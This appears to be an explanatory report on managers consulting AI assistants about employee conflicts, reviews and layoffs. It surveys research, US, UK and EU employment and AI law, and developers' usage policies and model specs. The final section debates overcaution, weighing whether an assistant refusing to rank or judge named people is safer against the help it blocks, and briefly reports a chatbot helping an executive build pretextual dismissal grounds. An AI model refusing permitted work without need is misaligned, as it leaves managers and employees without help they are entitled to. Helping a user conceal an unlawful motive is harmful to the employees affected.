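These rates are higher than a manager should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that had made another model fail. They also tuned the third instruction to the rules they were scoring. The effect of instructions is still large enough to be useful. For a decision about an employee, the accuracy instruction looks like the better choice, since a brusque reply would harm the manager less than a false accusation would harm Leo.

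### Coaching and rehearsal

Without an assistant, a manager would often get no advice. Coaching is expensive, companies tend to reserve it for senior people, and a new manager in a small firm may not have an HR department to call. Human coaches and friends also hear only the manager's side. A good coach deals with this by asking questions, and an assistant can do the same.

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compared two ten-month randomized trials, one with human coaches and one with a chatbot. Both kinds of coaching helped people reach their goals better than no coaching, and by the end the chatbot had done as well as the human coaches. But the chatbot followed a script for setting and pursuing personal goals and didn't have to judge a conflict, so the result supports using an assistant to plan and follow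 through more than it supports asking one who is right.

There is more direct evidence for practicing a hard conversation. Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Rehearsal*, built a system in which people argue with a simulated opponent and get feedback on their approach. Forty participants then faced a real person acting out a conflict, without help from the system. Compared with people who had studied the same theory from lecture material, those who had practiced used 67% fewer escalating moves and twice as many cooperative ones. The study was small, and the feedback followed an established theory of conflict resolution. A manager who asks ChatGPT to play Leo won't get that structure unless she requests it.

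Access to advice can help some people and harm others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs were given a GPT-4 business mentor over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor had no effect on performance. Those whose businesses had been doing well improved by about a fifth, while those who had been struggling did about 10% worse. Business advice isn't people management, but the result is a reason not to assume that the least experienced managers will gain most.

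Even a well-prepared conversation can backfire. In 1996 Kluger and DeNisi pooled 607 comparisons, with 23,663 observations, of people who had and hadn't received feedback on their performance. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Chance explains only part of this, because with about 39 observations per comparison, it would make roughly one result in ten negative if the true effect were the same everywhere.

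Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback, whether praise or criticism, works less well when it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. "You're undermining me" makes the employee defend his character, whereas "The client heard two delivery dates on Tuesday" gives him and the manager a problem to solve. An assistant can easily help with that rewording, but only if the manager knows what happened on Tuesday.

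### One conflict in two prompts

Suppose Leo's manager types:

> One of my reports is undermining me. He contradicted me in front of everyone in three client meetings this quarter. He sent our cost figures to my director without copying me, and he has stopped coming to our weekly one-to-one. How do I stop this?

That evening, Leo asks an assistant about the same events:

> Three times this quarter my manager promised a client delivery dates we can't meet, and I had to correct the dates on the spot. Her director asked me for our cost figures, so I sent them. She moved our weekly one-to-one to a time when I'm on another call, and now she barely speaks to me. How do I deal with her?

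Every factual statement in both prompts can be true. An assistant that accepts each person's framing might tell her to document his behavior and warn him, and tell him to document hers and go to HR. Giving both prompts to an assistant in separate chats would show whether it does this. If it had only the manager's prompt, these questions would bring out most of what she left out:

| Question for the manager | Possible answer | How the advice changes |
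|---|---|---|
| What did he say in the three meetings, and was he right? | He corrected delivery dates, and he was right | Agree on dates with him before promising them |
| Could he have told you beforehand? | Yes, he saw the dates the day before | Ask him to raise such errors privately first |
| How many other client meetings did you both attend, and how did he behave in them? | 27, and he caused no trouble | Treat the corrections as a specific problem, not a campaign |
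| Did your director ask him for the figures? | Yes | Ask him to copy you next time |
| Did anything change when he stopped coming to the one-to-ones? | I moved them | Find a time that suits both |
| Have you asked him about any of this? | No | Talk to him before considering a warning |

The second question matters because Leo's account is selective too. He doesn't mention that he could have spared his manager the embarrassment. Other answers would support her. A firm conversation about his conduct would be reasonable if her dates were right, nobody had asked him for the figures, and he was free at the new time.

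She can check most of these answers in her calendar, her email and the meeting notes, but only Leo can explain why he spoke up in front of the client. An assistant asked to imagine his reasons would have to construct them from her description, which is a poor substitute for asking him. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between partners, cites 25 experiments in which people judged another person more accurately after asking for that person's perspective, but not after trying to imagine it. She could start with "I gave the client one date on Tuesday and you gave another. What did you know that I didn't?"

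## Which employment and AI laws apply

If a manager dismisses someone on an AI assistant's advice, discrimination and dismissal law covers the decision, however she reached it. Newer laws on automated tools can also apply to how she reached it, but lawmakers wrote most of them with tools that employers buy in mind.

Suppose a manager has to dismiss two of her five claims handlers because their jobs are being cut. In December 2026 she pastes her notes on all five into her personal ChatGPT account, asks for a ranking and dismisses the bottom two, who are 57 and 61. The other three are under 40. Nobody else knows about the chat. The questions for each law are whether it applies to a manager who only asked an assistant, what it requires of her employer, and who would find out about the chat.

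### Discrimination law

The three US federal statutes that matter most are Title VII, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects workers aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers disability. Proskauer names all three as sources of legal risk for employers whose managers use AI on personnel matters. They apply to the manager just as they would if she had ranked the team on paper.

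*Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and it requires a discriminatory motive. If the manager calls the 61-year-old "set in his ways" because of his age, and the assistant turns this into a low score for adaptability, the motive is still hers. A motive is harder to find if her notes were fair and the model itself gave older people lower scores. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor causes an unbiased colleague to dismiss an employee. That theory requires a person who intended to harm the employee, so it probably doesn't cover bias that comes from a model.

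*Disparate impact* fits a biased model better because it requires no motive. It means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without a good enough business reason. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company had required a high school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black workers than White ones. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. Age claims are harder to win, since the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

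These claims also need statistical evidence, which a team of five is too small to provide. There are ten ways to choose two people out of five, so chance alone would produce the most lopsided outcome, choosing the two oldest, one time in ten. Courts often look for a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) makes it hard for workers to challenge many managers' decisions in a single lawsuit. The Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotions, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. An employer whose managers each consult ChatGPT could argue that they also used their own discretion. The workers could reply that the shared model is the common practice connecting the decisions, if they could show that the managers used it.

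The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC then told its staff to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone. In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. But Title VII still contains the 1991 provision on disparate impact, so workers can bring these claims themselves, and many states have their own versions of the law.

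Most individual discrimination cases depend on whether the employer's stated reason is a *pretext*. Usually, the employee first presents facts that suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the employee tries to show that it is false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from a false explanation together with the employee's initial evidence.

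Dismissing the two workers because ChatGPT ranked them last is lawful, even if the reason is poor, because American courts generally don't punish employers for poor judgment. The manager takes a greater legal risk if she hides the chat. If the dismissal letters say that she scored everyone against a skills matrix, and no matrix existed, the workers could show a jury that her explanation was false. Krafton's replacement reasons hurt it in a similar way in Delaware.

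Laid-off workers may be able to see the pattern of ages in a layoff without suing. An American employer that offers severance pay to two or more people in a layoff, in return for giving up age discrimination claims, must list the job titles and ages of those it selected and those it kept. It must also give the people receiving the offer 45 days to consider it. The list would not include information about the assistant.

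### Dismissal law in Britain and Germany

British and EU law also forbids intentional discrimination and unjustified practices that disadvantage a group. Employers there also need a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss workers, a protection most Americans lack. In Britain, an employee with two years' service can challenge a redundancy as unfair, and from January 2027 six months' service will be enough. The employer should consult her before deciding, use criteria it can justify, and give her a real chance to dispute how it applied them. A manager who had only a chatbot's ranking would struggle to explain her scores.

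In Germany, the performance ranking she asked for would be of little use. When an employer covered by the dismissal protection act chooses which of several comparable employees to dismiss, it must weigh their length of service, age, dependents and any severe disability, so the two oldest claims handlers might be among the better protected. If the workplace has a works council, an elected body that represents staff, the employer must also give it the reasons before dismissing anyone, or the dismissal is void.

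### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first American law to require bias audits of hiring tools. It covers software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its discretion. The city's rules limit this phrase to three situations:

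- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way.

A manager meets this test by following an assistant's ranking, but not by treating it as one opinion among several. The law applies only to screening people for hiring or promotion, so it doesn't cover the two redundancies. If the manager were choosing whom to promote, her employer would need an independent bias audit from the past year, a published summary of it, and to give the candidates ten business days' notice.

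Even employers with procured tools have rarely published these documents. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool passes the threshold. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies.

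Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and other terms of employment. Employers must also notify workers that they use AI for these purposes. The act's definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, the kind that writes text, and the act applies to employers with one or more employees.

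As worded, the Illinois act covers the manager's chat. A company acts through its managers and she was doing its business, so the employer would seem to have only a weak argument that it wasn't "using" AI because she acted without its knowledge. The employer would then have broken the notice rule without knowing that she had used AI.

### California's three sets of rules

California has approached the subject through civil rights law, privacy law and labor law, and each sets a different threshold.

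Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council took effect in October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, so they almost certainly cover the ranking. They don't require an audit or a notice, but employers must keep the data from such systems for four years. A court may also consider whether the employer tested for bias, which a manager who asks an assistant on her own normally hasn't done.

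The privacy rules are much narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that they take effect on January 1, 2027 and reach only businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that no human is genuinely involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager has the authority, but if she simply copied the ranking, she may not meet the other two conditions. In that case, her employer would owe the workers advance notice, access to information and, in some cases, a way to opt out.

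The newest law, California's SB 947, forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state has such a ban. Governor Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. In 2025 he vetoed a broader version that would have required written notice to employees and applicants that AI was involved in employment decisions, according to Ogletree Deakins.

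If an employer relies *primarily* on the system, a human must corroborate the result, and the employee must get a written notice at the time of the decision. The notice must disclose this reliance and name a contact person. The employee can also ask for a description of her data that the system used.

It is debatable whether a chatbot is an "automated decision system". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes such systems as typically using predictive AI and gives ChatGPT as an example of generative AI instead. But the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), does not limit the term to predictive AI. It covers any AI process that issues a simplified output, such as a recommendation, to "assist or replace" human discretion. A ranked list of five people fits that description, though a long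 discussion of what the team will need next year might not.

The final act's duty to corroborate is weaker than the June draft's, which required an independent investigation by a human reviewer. It now lets the employer use the same data that produced the output, and it lists managers' evaluations first among acceptable evidence. The manager could therefore check the ranking against the same notes that produced it.

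The act makes it easier to prove a violation. Once someone has shown that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But this clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently because of a drafting slip. Earlier drafts used "deactivation" to mean cutting off a platform worker, such as a driver, so an employer could argue that the clause doesn't cover dismissals. Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

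Newsom also signed SB 951 that day, but it doesn't apply here. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, it requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. It concerns jobs that AI replaces, not the use of AI to help choose whom to lay off, and two redundancies are far below the number that triggers it.

### Colorado's second attempt

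In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest state AI law in the country, which required risk management and impact assessments for AI systems. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and in April the AI company xAI sued to block it. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* explains that the Justice Department sought to join the suit, arguing that the state could not constitutionally force companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. A judge suspended enforcement, and in May, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

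The new act covers technology that "materially influences" an employment decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, technology does this when it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending. This test is easier to meet than New York's or SB 947's, and the redundancy ranking meets it. A manager who uses an assistant only to summarize her notes or draft a letter falls outside the act.

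An employer that uses such technology has four main duties:

1. It must give notice beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, it must explain the decision and the technology's part in it.
3. On request, it must let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained human reconsider the decision.
4. It must keep records for three years.

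A general chatbot is exempt if nobody "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended" it for such decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. It is uncertain whether ChatGPT meets either condition. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbade automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, which isn't a ban on using ChatGPT in them. The act also refers to what "a person" intended. If this includes the manager, the exemption doesn't apply whenever a manager asks a chatbot whom to dismiss. If it means only the seller, the exemption could cover most informal use, provided the policy is strict enough.

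The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 and may use them to clarify what counts as material influence. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a presumption of material influence in the October draft. He also complains that businesses have too little time to comply, and that the attorney general's stated plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. A single manager's secret chat is far from that kind of violation. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem, so the two claims handlers could not sue over a missing notice. They could still sue for discrimination, and under the act, using an automated tool is no defense.

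### The EU AI Act and a change of purpose

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. In employment, these include systems intended for recruiting people, evaluating their performance, or deciding on promotion or dismissal. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so one manager asking a general assistant about redundancies doesn't make it high-risk for everyone.

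However, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before use. No employer could complete these for one chat. Whether a single question changes a system's purpose is unsettled. An HR department that sets up a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions to score staff has plainly changed its purpose, but a manager who types one question has arguably only misused a product. A rule that treated every such question as creating a new high-risk system would be hard to enforce.

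The act also places duties on the *deployer*, the organization that uses a high-risk system under its authority. An employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Anyone subject to a decision can be entitled to an explanation of the system's role. A system that performs only a minor preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, but not if it profiles people, which includes ranking five employees on their performance.

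None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect in summer 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk employment systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes. They generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

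### Decisions that a machine effectively makes

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, as a dismissal does. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An employer could once have argued that a human made the decision because a manager signed the dismissal letters.

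The Court of Justice made that answer less safe in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the borrower would have no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

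The redundancy ranking has the same gap, because the employer doesn't know how ChatGPT weighed the notes and OpenAI didn't dismiss anyone. A manager who follows the ranking without further thought draws strongly on it. But her case is arguably different, because she chose the question and wrote all the notes, whereas the lender only received a number. No ruling has settled how *SCHUFA* applies to a chat like hers.

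If Article 22 does apply, the employer would have difficulty complying, because none of the exceptions fits well. The employer would also have to give the workers meaningful information about how the assistant produced the ranking. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach a result. Asking the assistant afterwards why it ranked someone last would not meet this requirement, because models' stated reasons revealed bias poorly in the hiring experiments.

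The UK has relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act allows most decisions to be made without meaningful human involvement as long as there are safeguards. The employer must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain where the decision relies on health or other special-category data. A sick-leave record in a British manager's notes could therefore matter more legally than the use of the assistant.

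### One ranking under each law

The table applies each law to the same two dismissals in December 2026, as if the manager worked in each place in turn.

| Law | Does it reach her? | What it requires | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal discrimination law | Yes | No discrimination | The workers, if they sue and obtain the chat |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No, it omits layoffs | Nothing here | Nobody |
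| Illinois Human Rights Act | Probably | Notice of AI use, no discriminatory effect | The state or a court, if a worker files a charge |
| California civil rights regulations | Yes | No discrimination, four years of records | The state or a court, if a worker complains |
| California privacy rules | Not until January 1, 2027, and then only if she copied the ranking | Notice, access, sometimes an opt-out | The state, if it investigates |
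| California SB 947 | Not until July 1, 2027, then probably | Human corroboration and notice | The Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor, after a tip |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not until January 1, 2027, then unless the chatbot exemption applies | Notice, explanation, human review | The attorney general, after a tip |
| EU AI Act | Not until December 2, 2027, and then doubtful | Oversight, logs, telling workers | A regulator or works council, if someone reports it |
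| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, after *SCHUFA* | An exception that permits the decision, and an explanation | The workers, through an access request |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Only if her involvement wasn't meaningful | Information and a chance to contest | The workers, through an access request |
| British unfair dismissal law | Yes, if they have enough service | Consultation and fair criteria | The workers may suspect it during consultation |

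Most of the rules on automated tools would not apply if she had used the ranking to test her own judgment, by scoring the team first, checking the work records and keeping her own order where the records supported it. Illinois's notice rule might still apply, and discrimination law would apply as before.

### Whether existing law is enough

Some people think the laws governing personnel decisions themselves are sufficient. The two claims handlers lose the same jobs whether their manager consulted ChatGPT, consulted a friend or acted on her own prejudices, and a ban on age discrimination covers all three cases. The ban also doesn't need rewriting for each new product. Notice rules can burden employers without helping anyone, since a worker who learns that AI played a part still doesn't know whether the decision was wrong. Newsom made a related objection in his 2025 veto letter. Fisher Phillips'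 *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* quotes his complaint about "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied to even "the most innocuous tools", such as scheduling software.

Supporters of new rules reply that workers can't challenge what they can't see. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center goes too far when she says there are "literally no rules of the road" for algorithmic management (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*), because discrimination law has always applied. But that law depends on someone suspecting discrimination, and an individual worker has little reason to suspect a small bias that only an audit would detect.

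Informal use also defeats the new rules. An employer can't audit or disclose a chat it doesn't know about, and SB 947 shifts the burden of proof only after someone has shown that the employer used a system. New York's two complaints in two years suggest that this is rarely shown even for procured tools. When a manager uses a private account, notice duties mostly increase the penalty after the chat comes to light for another reason.

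Rules that make an employer explain a decision before it is final apply even if no one finds out that the manager used an assistant. In a British consultation, the 61-year-old could ask why he scored below a colleague with twice as many open claims, and the manager would have to justify the score from the work records or reconsider it. Such procedures take time and wouldn't reveal a small bias in the model, but they would give him a chance to correct the notes the assistant relied on.

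## How the assistant should respond

Most of these laws concern what the employer does after the manager takes the advice. The companies that make assistants can influence the advice itself. They publish rules about it in usage policies, which set out what people may do with a product, and in behavior documents, which describe how the developer wants its models to answer.

### What the usage policies require of a manager

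OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list employment among those areas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in employment "without human supervision." A manager who asks for a ranking, reads it and dismisses the person at the bottom probably complies with both policies, because she reviewed the ranking herself. Neither company specifies how careful her review has to be. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people mostly followed severely biased advice even though they made every choice themselves.

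Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reported that an earlier version of Anthropic's usage policy applied its employment requirements only to consumer-facing outputs, which would not include an answer that a manager kept to herself. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now covers anyone who uses its products for a recommendation on hiring, ranking candidates, promotion, pay, discipline or dismissal, or to evaluate a worker's performance. Someone with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The user must also make sure that the person affected knows AI produced it.

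A manager who follows Claude's ranking and tells the employee nothing therefore breaks Anthropic's policy, even if she read the answer carefully. The policy exempts internal drafting and analysis that is not the final recommendation, as well as help carrying out a decision a person has already made. The table applies the three policies to four uses.

| What the manager does | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic |
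|---|---|---|
| Lets software dismiss people with nobody checking | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Asks for a ranking, reads it and follows it | Probably allowed | Allowed if she is qualified, reviews it properly and tells the employee |
| Asks for a summary of work records and ranks people herself | Allowed | Probably exempt |
| Asks for help wording a dismissal she has already decided on | Allowed | Exempt |

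The disclosure rule depends largely on the manager's honesty. Anthropic monitors how people use its products, but it cannot tell from a chat whether she later told Ben that she had used AI. Claude could at least remind her to tell him.

Other clauses, read literally, could apply to ordinary questions about employees. OpenAI prohibits evaluating people based on their "social behavior" or "personal traits," which could cover a review that discusses an employee's attitude. It also prohibits inferring someone's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, which could cover a manager who asks whether Leo is angry with her. OpenAI probably didn't intend to ban performance reviews, since its examples include social scoring and profiling, but the policy doesn't define the limit.

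The July 2025 version of Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* applies to customers' use of its AI services even when people take part in the decisions. It requires customers to give the notices and obtain the consents that the law demands for other people's data. It also forbids any use that can harm individuals, which, taken literally, would rule out using the services for any layoff.

None of these policies bans advice on personnel decisions outright, so they may not be strict enough for the chatbot exemption in Colorado's new law.

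### What developers want from the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's main document on how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority. Users cannot override the highest-level rules, but they can change many of the defaults by asking. The table shows the instructions in the October 2025 version that matter most for a chat about an employee.

| Subject | What OpenAI wants the model to do | Can the manager override it? |
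|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Apply the same standards to similar cases and ignore protected traits, unless law or context requires otherwise | No |
| Privacy | Refuse requests for private information about people, but work with private material that the user supplies | No |
| Unlawful plans | Refuse to help once the user has indicated an unlawful intent | No |
| Honesty | Avoid misleading the user or other people, including by leaving out important facts | Yes, explicitly |
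| Objectivity | Give an accurate and balanced account | Yes, explicitly |
| Abuse | Avoid gratuitous negativity about individuals | Yes, explicitly |

The fairness rule includes an example close to a matched-pair test. If a user asks the model to score a student's proof, first under the name Mike and then under the name Maria, the score should be the same. The privacy rule protects an absent employee less. It would stop a stranger from getting an employee's home address, but a manager can paste in a file about the employee's sick leave and ask for a summary, because OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have permission to share what they provide.

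On sycophancy, OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee who politely objects to a bad idea but respects the user's final decision. If someone complains about a coworker's slow typing, the model should sympathize without mocking the coworker. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "My report is undermining me" contains such a premise.

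Another example in the Model Spec concerns a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. OpenAI considers a plain "yes" a violation because it makes the decision for her. A manager's question, "Should I fire Steve?", seems similar, but Steve bears most of the consequences. Leaving the decision to the manager respects her independence but doesn't help Steve unless the assistant also questions her evidence. OpenAI asks the model to consider third parties' likely goals and preferences, but only to help it interpret the user's instructions, which is weaker than a duty to treat Steve fairly.

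Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranked rules and more on the model's judgment. It tells Claude to avoid flattery and to weigh harm to people outside the conversation, like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect others. This gives Claude a clearer reason to consider Ben's interests in its answer, but the reliance on judgment makes it harder to predict how Claude will handle a particular request.

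Microsoft published a draft code of its own in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document on keeping humans in control of very advanced AI, meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The code covers Microsoft's in-house AI, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), but Copilot has also relied on OpenAI's models. In a chat about layoffs, the human in control is the manager, so the principle supports leaving the decision to her. But Ben needs protection from her mistakes as well as the software's.

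These documents describe intended behavior. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. It also points out that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the chat. For example, an assistant advising a manager may not know whether HR will review the decision closely before anyone loses a job, or whether anyone will review it at all.

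### Whether to rank or judge people at all

One argument for helping as asked is that the manager's employer gave her the decision and will hold her responsible for it, while nobody in the company can hold the assistant responsible. Helping also treats her as an adult who knows the team and can ignore bad advice. If the assistant refuses, she still has to cut a post by Friday with the same notes. Refusals would hurt most in small firms, where managers have no HR department to ask.

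But it gives Ben almost no protection. Being responsible for the decision doesn't make her notes complete, and she can't disregard an error she hasn't noticed. She may also have less authority than she implies, because many employers require HR to approve a dismissal.

A second position is that an assistant should never rank or judge named people. It has not met them, and a numbered list looks more certain than three lines of notes can justify. A firm rule would also stop one model's preferences from influencing hundreds of managers' decisions, and the assistant might be less likely to give in to a manager who keeps arguing.

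But that rule would block a lot of good help. The assistant could not compare three people's error rates or point out that the manager's ranking contradicts her records. Rilke and Sliwka found that models can be good at such work when they have objective data. A manager could also get around the rule by calling the three people A, B and C, which she should do anyway to protect their privacy and reduce bias. If the assistant refuses, she will rank them herself, which could leave Ben worse off if she is more biased than the model. Refusing is also paternalistic, because it implies that she can't be trusted with an imperfect second opinion.

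The third position is that the assistant should help under certain conditions. It asks for evidence and for the employee's account, and explains what it cannot know. It keeps drafting separate from deciding, so that polishing a letter doesn't turn into endorsing the dismissal. It points out legal risks and refuses to invent grounds for dismissal. This approach keeps most of the benefit of helping and addresses the main weakness of the advice, its reliance on one person's account.

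Conditions on the assistant's help can also fail. A hurried manager can type "yes, I've checked" without checking, and the assistant can't verify it. The assistant's questions about an employee can lead the manager to share more personal data than the first prompt contained. If every answer comes with several warnings, people will stop reading them, and an experienced manager will reasonably feel lectured.

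Still, the third position seems best if the conditions depend on how the answer will be used. The assistant can correct the grammar of a warning letter without asking questions. To write the letter's accusations, it needs facts, and to rank people for a layoff, it needs the same facts about each of them. It should ask only for information that could change its answer, and should ask about the work before the person. If it lacks the facts to rank people, it should decline for that reason. It should refuse outright only in a few cases, such as requests to invent facts, deceive the employee or act on an unlawful reason.

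### A request to rank three people for a layoff

The manager pastes in her notes on Ana, Ben and a third colleague, Carla, and asks whom to let go. A weak reply picks Ben because he missed deadlines, took sick days and argued with Sam in March. Another weak reply refuses to discuss individuals and recommends a lawyer. A better one could read:

> I can't tell from these notes who should go. They cover different months for each person, and I've left out the sick days because counting them could penalize someone for an illness. I suggest first choosing two or three criteria that fit the work the team will have after the cut. If you then give me the same facts about all three people over the past twelve months, such as deadlines met and errors found, without their names, I can show you how they compare and where the order depends on your priorities. I'd also ask HR now what consultation the company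 owes them.

Suppose she comes back with scores out of 5, based on work records:

| | Accuracy | Work with clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 |

If accuracy has a weight of *w* and client work has a weight of 1 − *w*, Ana's total is 2 + 2*w*, Ben's is 4 − 2*w*, and Carla's is always 3. Ben comes last if accuracy counts for more than half, and Ana does if it counts for less. Carla never comes last on her own. At a weight of 60% for accuracy, the totals are 3.2 for Ana, 2.8 for Ben and 3.0 for Carla.

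The assistant should therefore say that the choice between Ana and Ben depends on what the remaining job requires, which is for the employer to decide. It should also mention that a single point on either scale could reverse a gap this small. If the assistant named only the person with the lowest total, the manager would not learn that her choice of weights had determined the result. She should set the weights before she sees the totals, because otherwise she could adjust them until the person she already had in mind comes last.

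### A request for a poor review from vague notes

Suppose a manager writes, "Bad attitude, quality slipping, not a team player. Make this a professional review with a rating of below expectations." A weak reply would be three polished paragraphs about a need for greater accountability, with no more evidence than her notes contain.

The assistant could instead return a draft with the missing facts left blank:

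> Between [dates], [number] of your [total] reports came back for correction. The most serious error was [what happened], and it caused [effect]. When we discussed it on [date], you said [the employee's account]. By [date], I would like to see [a result we can both check].

The assistant can then explain that it left out "bad attitude" and "not a team player" because they don't describe anything the employee did, and that she can replace them with an incident. It should also leave the rating blank until she has filled in the rest. If she can't fill it in, the review has no support yet, and she can learn this before the employee sees it.

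This takes more of her time than a finished review would. If she replies that she has the figures and only wants the wording, the assistant should write it without questioning her further. It should refuse to invent plausible numbers to fill the blanks, because Anthropic explicitly prohibits creating falsified employment records and misleading information about a person.

### A request for grounds to dismiss someone who has complained

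A third manager writes that an employee, Priya, complained to HR last week that he gives the best shifts to men. He wants her gone and asks the assistant to search a year of her emails for grounds. If the assistant returns a list of late replies and sharp remarks, it has helped him hide his real reason, which he has already admitted to it. Krafton's chief executive got comparable help from ChatGPT.

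A bare refusal would be safer but would leave him to carry on alone. OpenAI recommends declining the prohibited part of a request and offering other ways to reach a legitimate goal. Here that could mean:

> I won't look for a reason to dismiss her. Punishing someone for a complaint about discrimination is usually illegal, even if the complaint turns out to be mistaken. I suggest asking HR whether someone else should make decisions about her while they look into it, and keeping your emails and notes, including this chat. If you recorded problems with her work before last week, I'd give HR those records with their dates.

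The request is harder to handle when the manager doesn't give his motive. For example, he may write only that Priya's work has been poor since spring, that she complained on Tuesday, and that he wants to know his options. He may be planning revenge, or he may be worried that a real problem will now look like an excuse. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions in unclear cases and not to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. The assistant can still ask when he first recorded the problems, because that question is about evidence.

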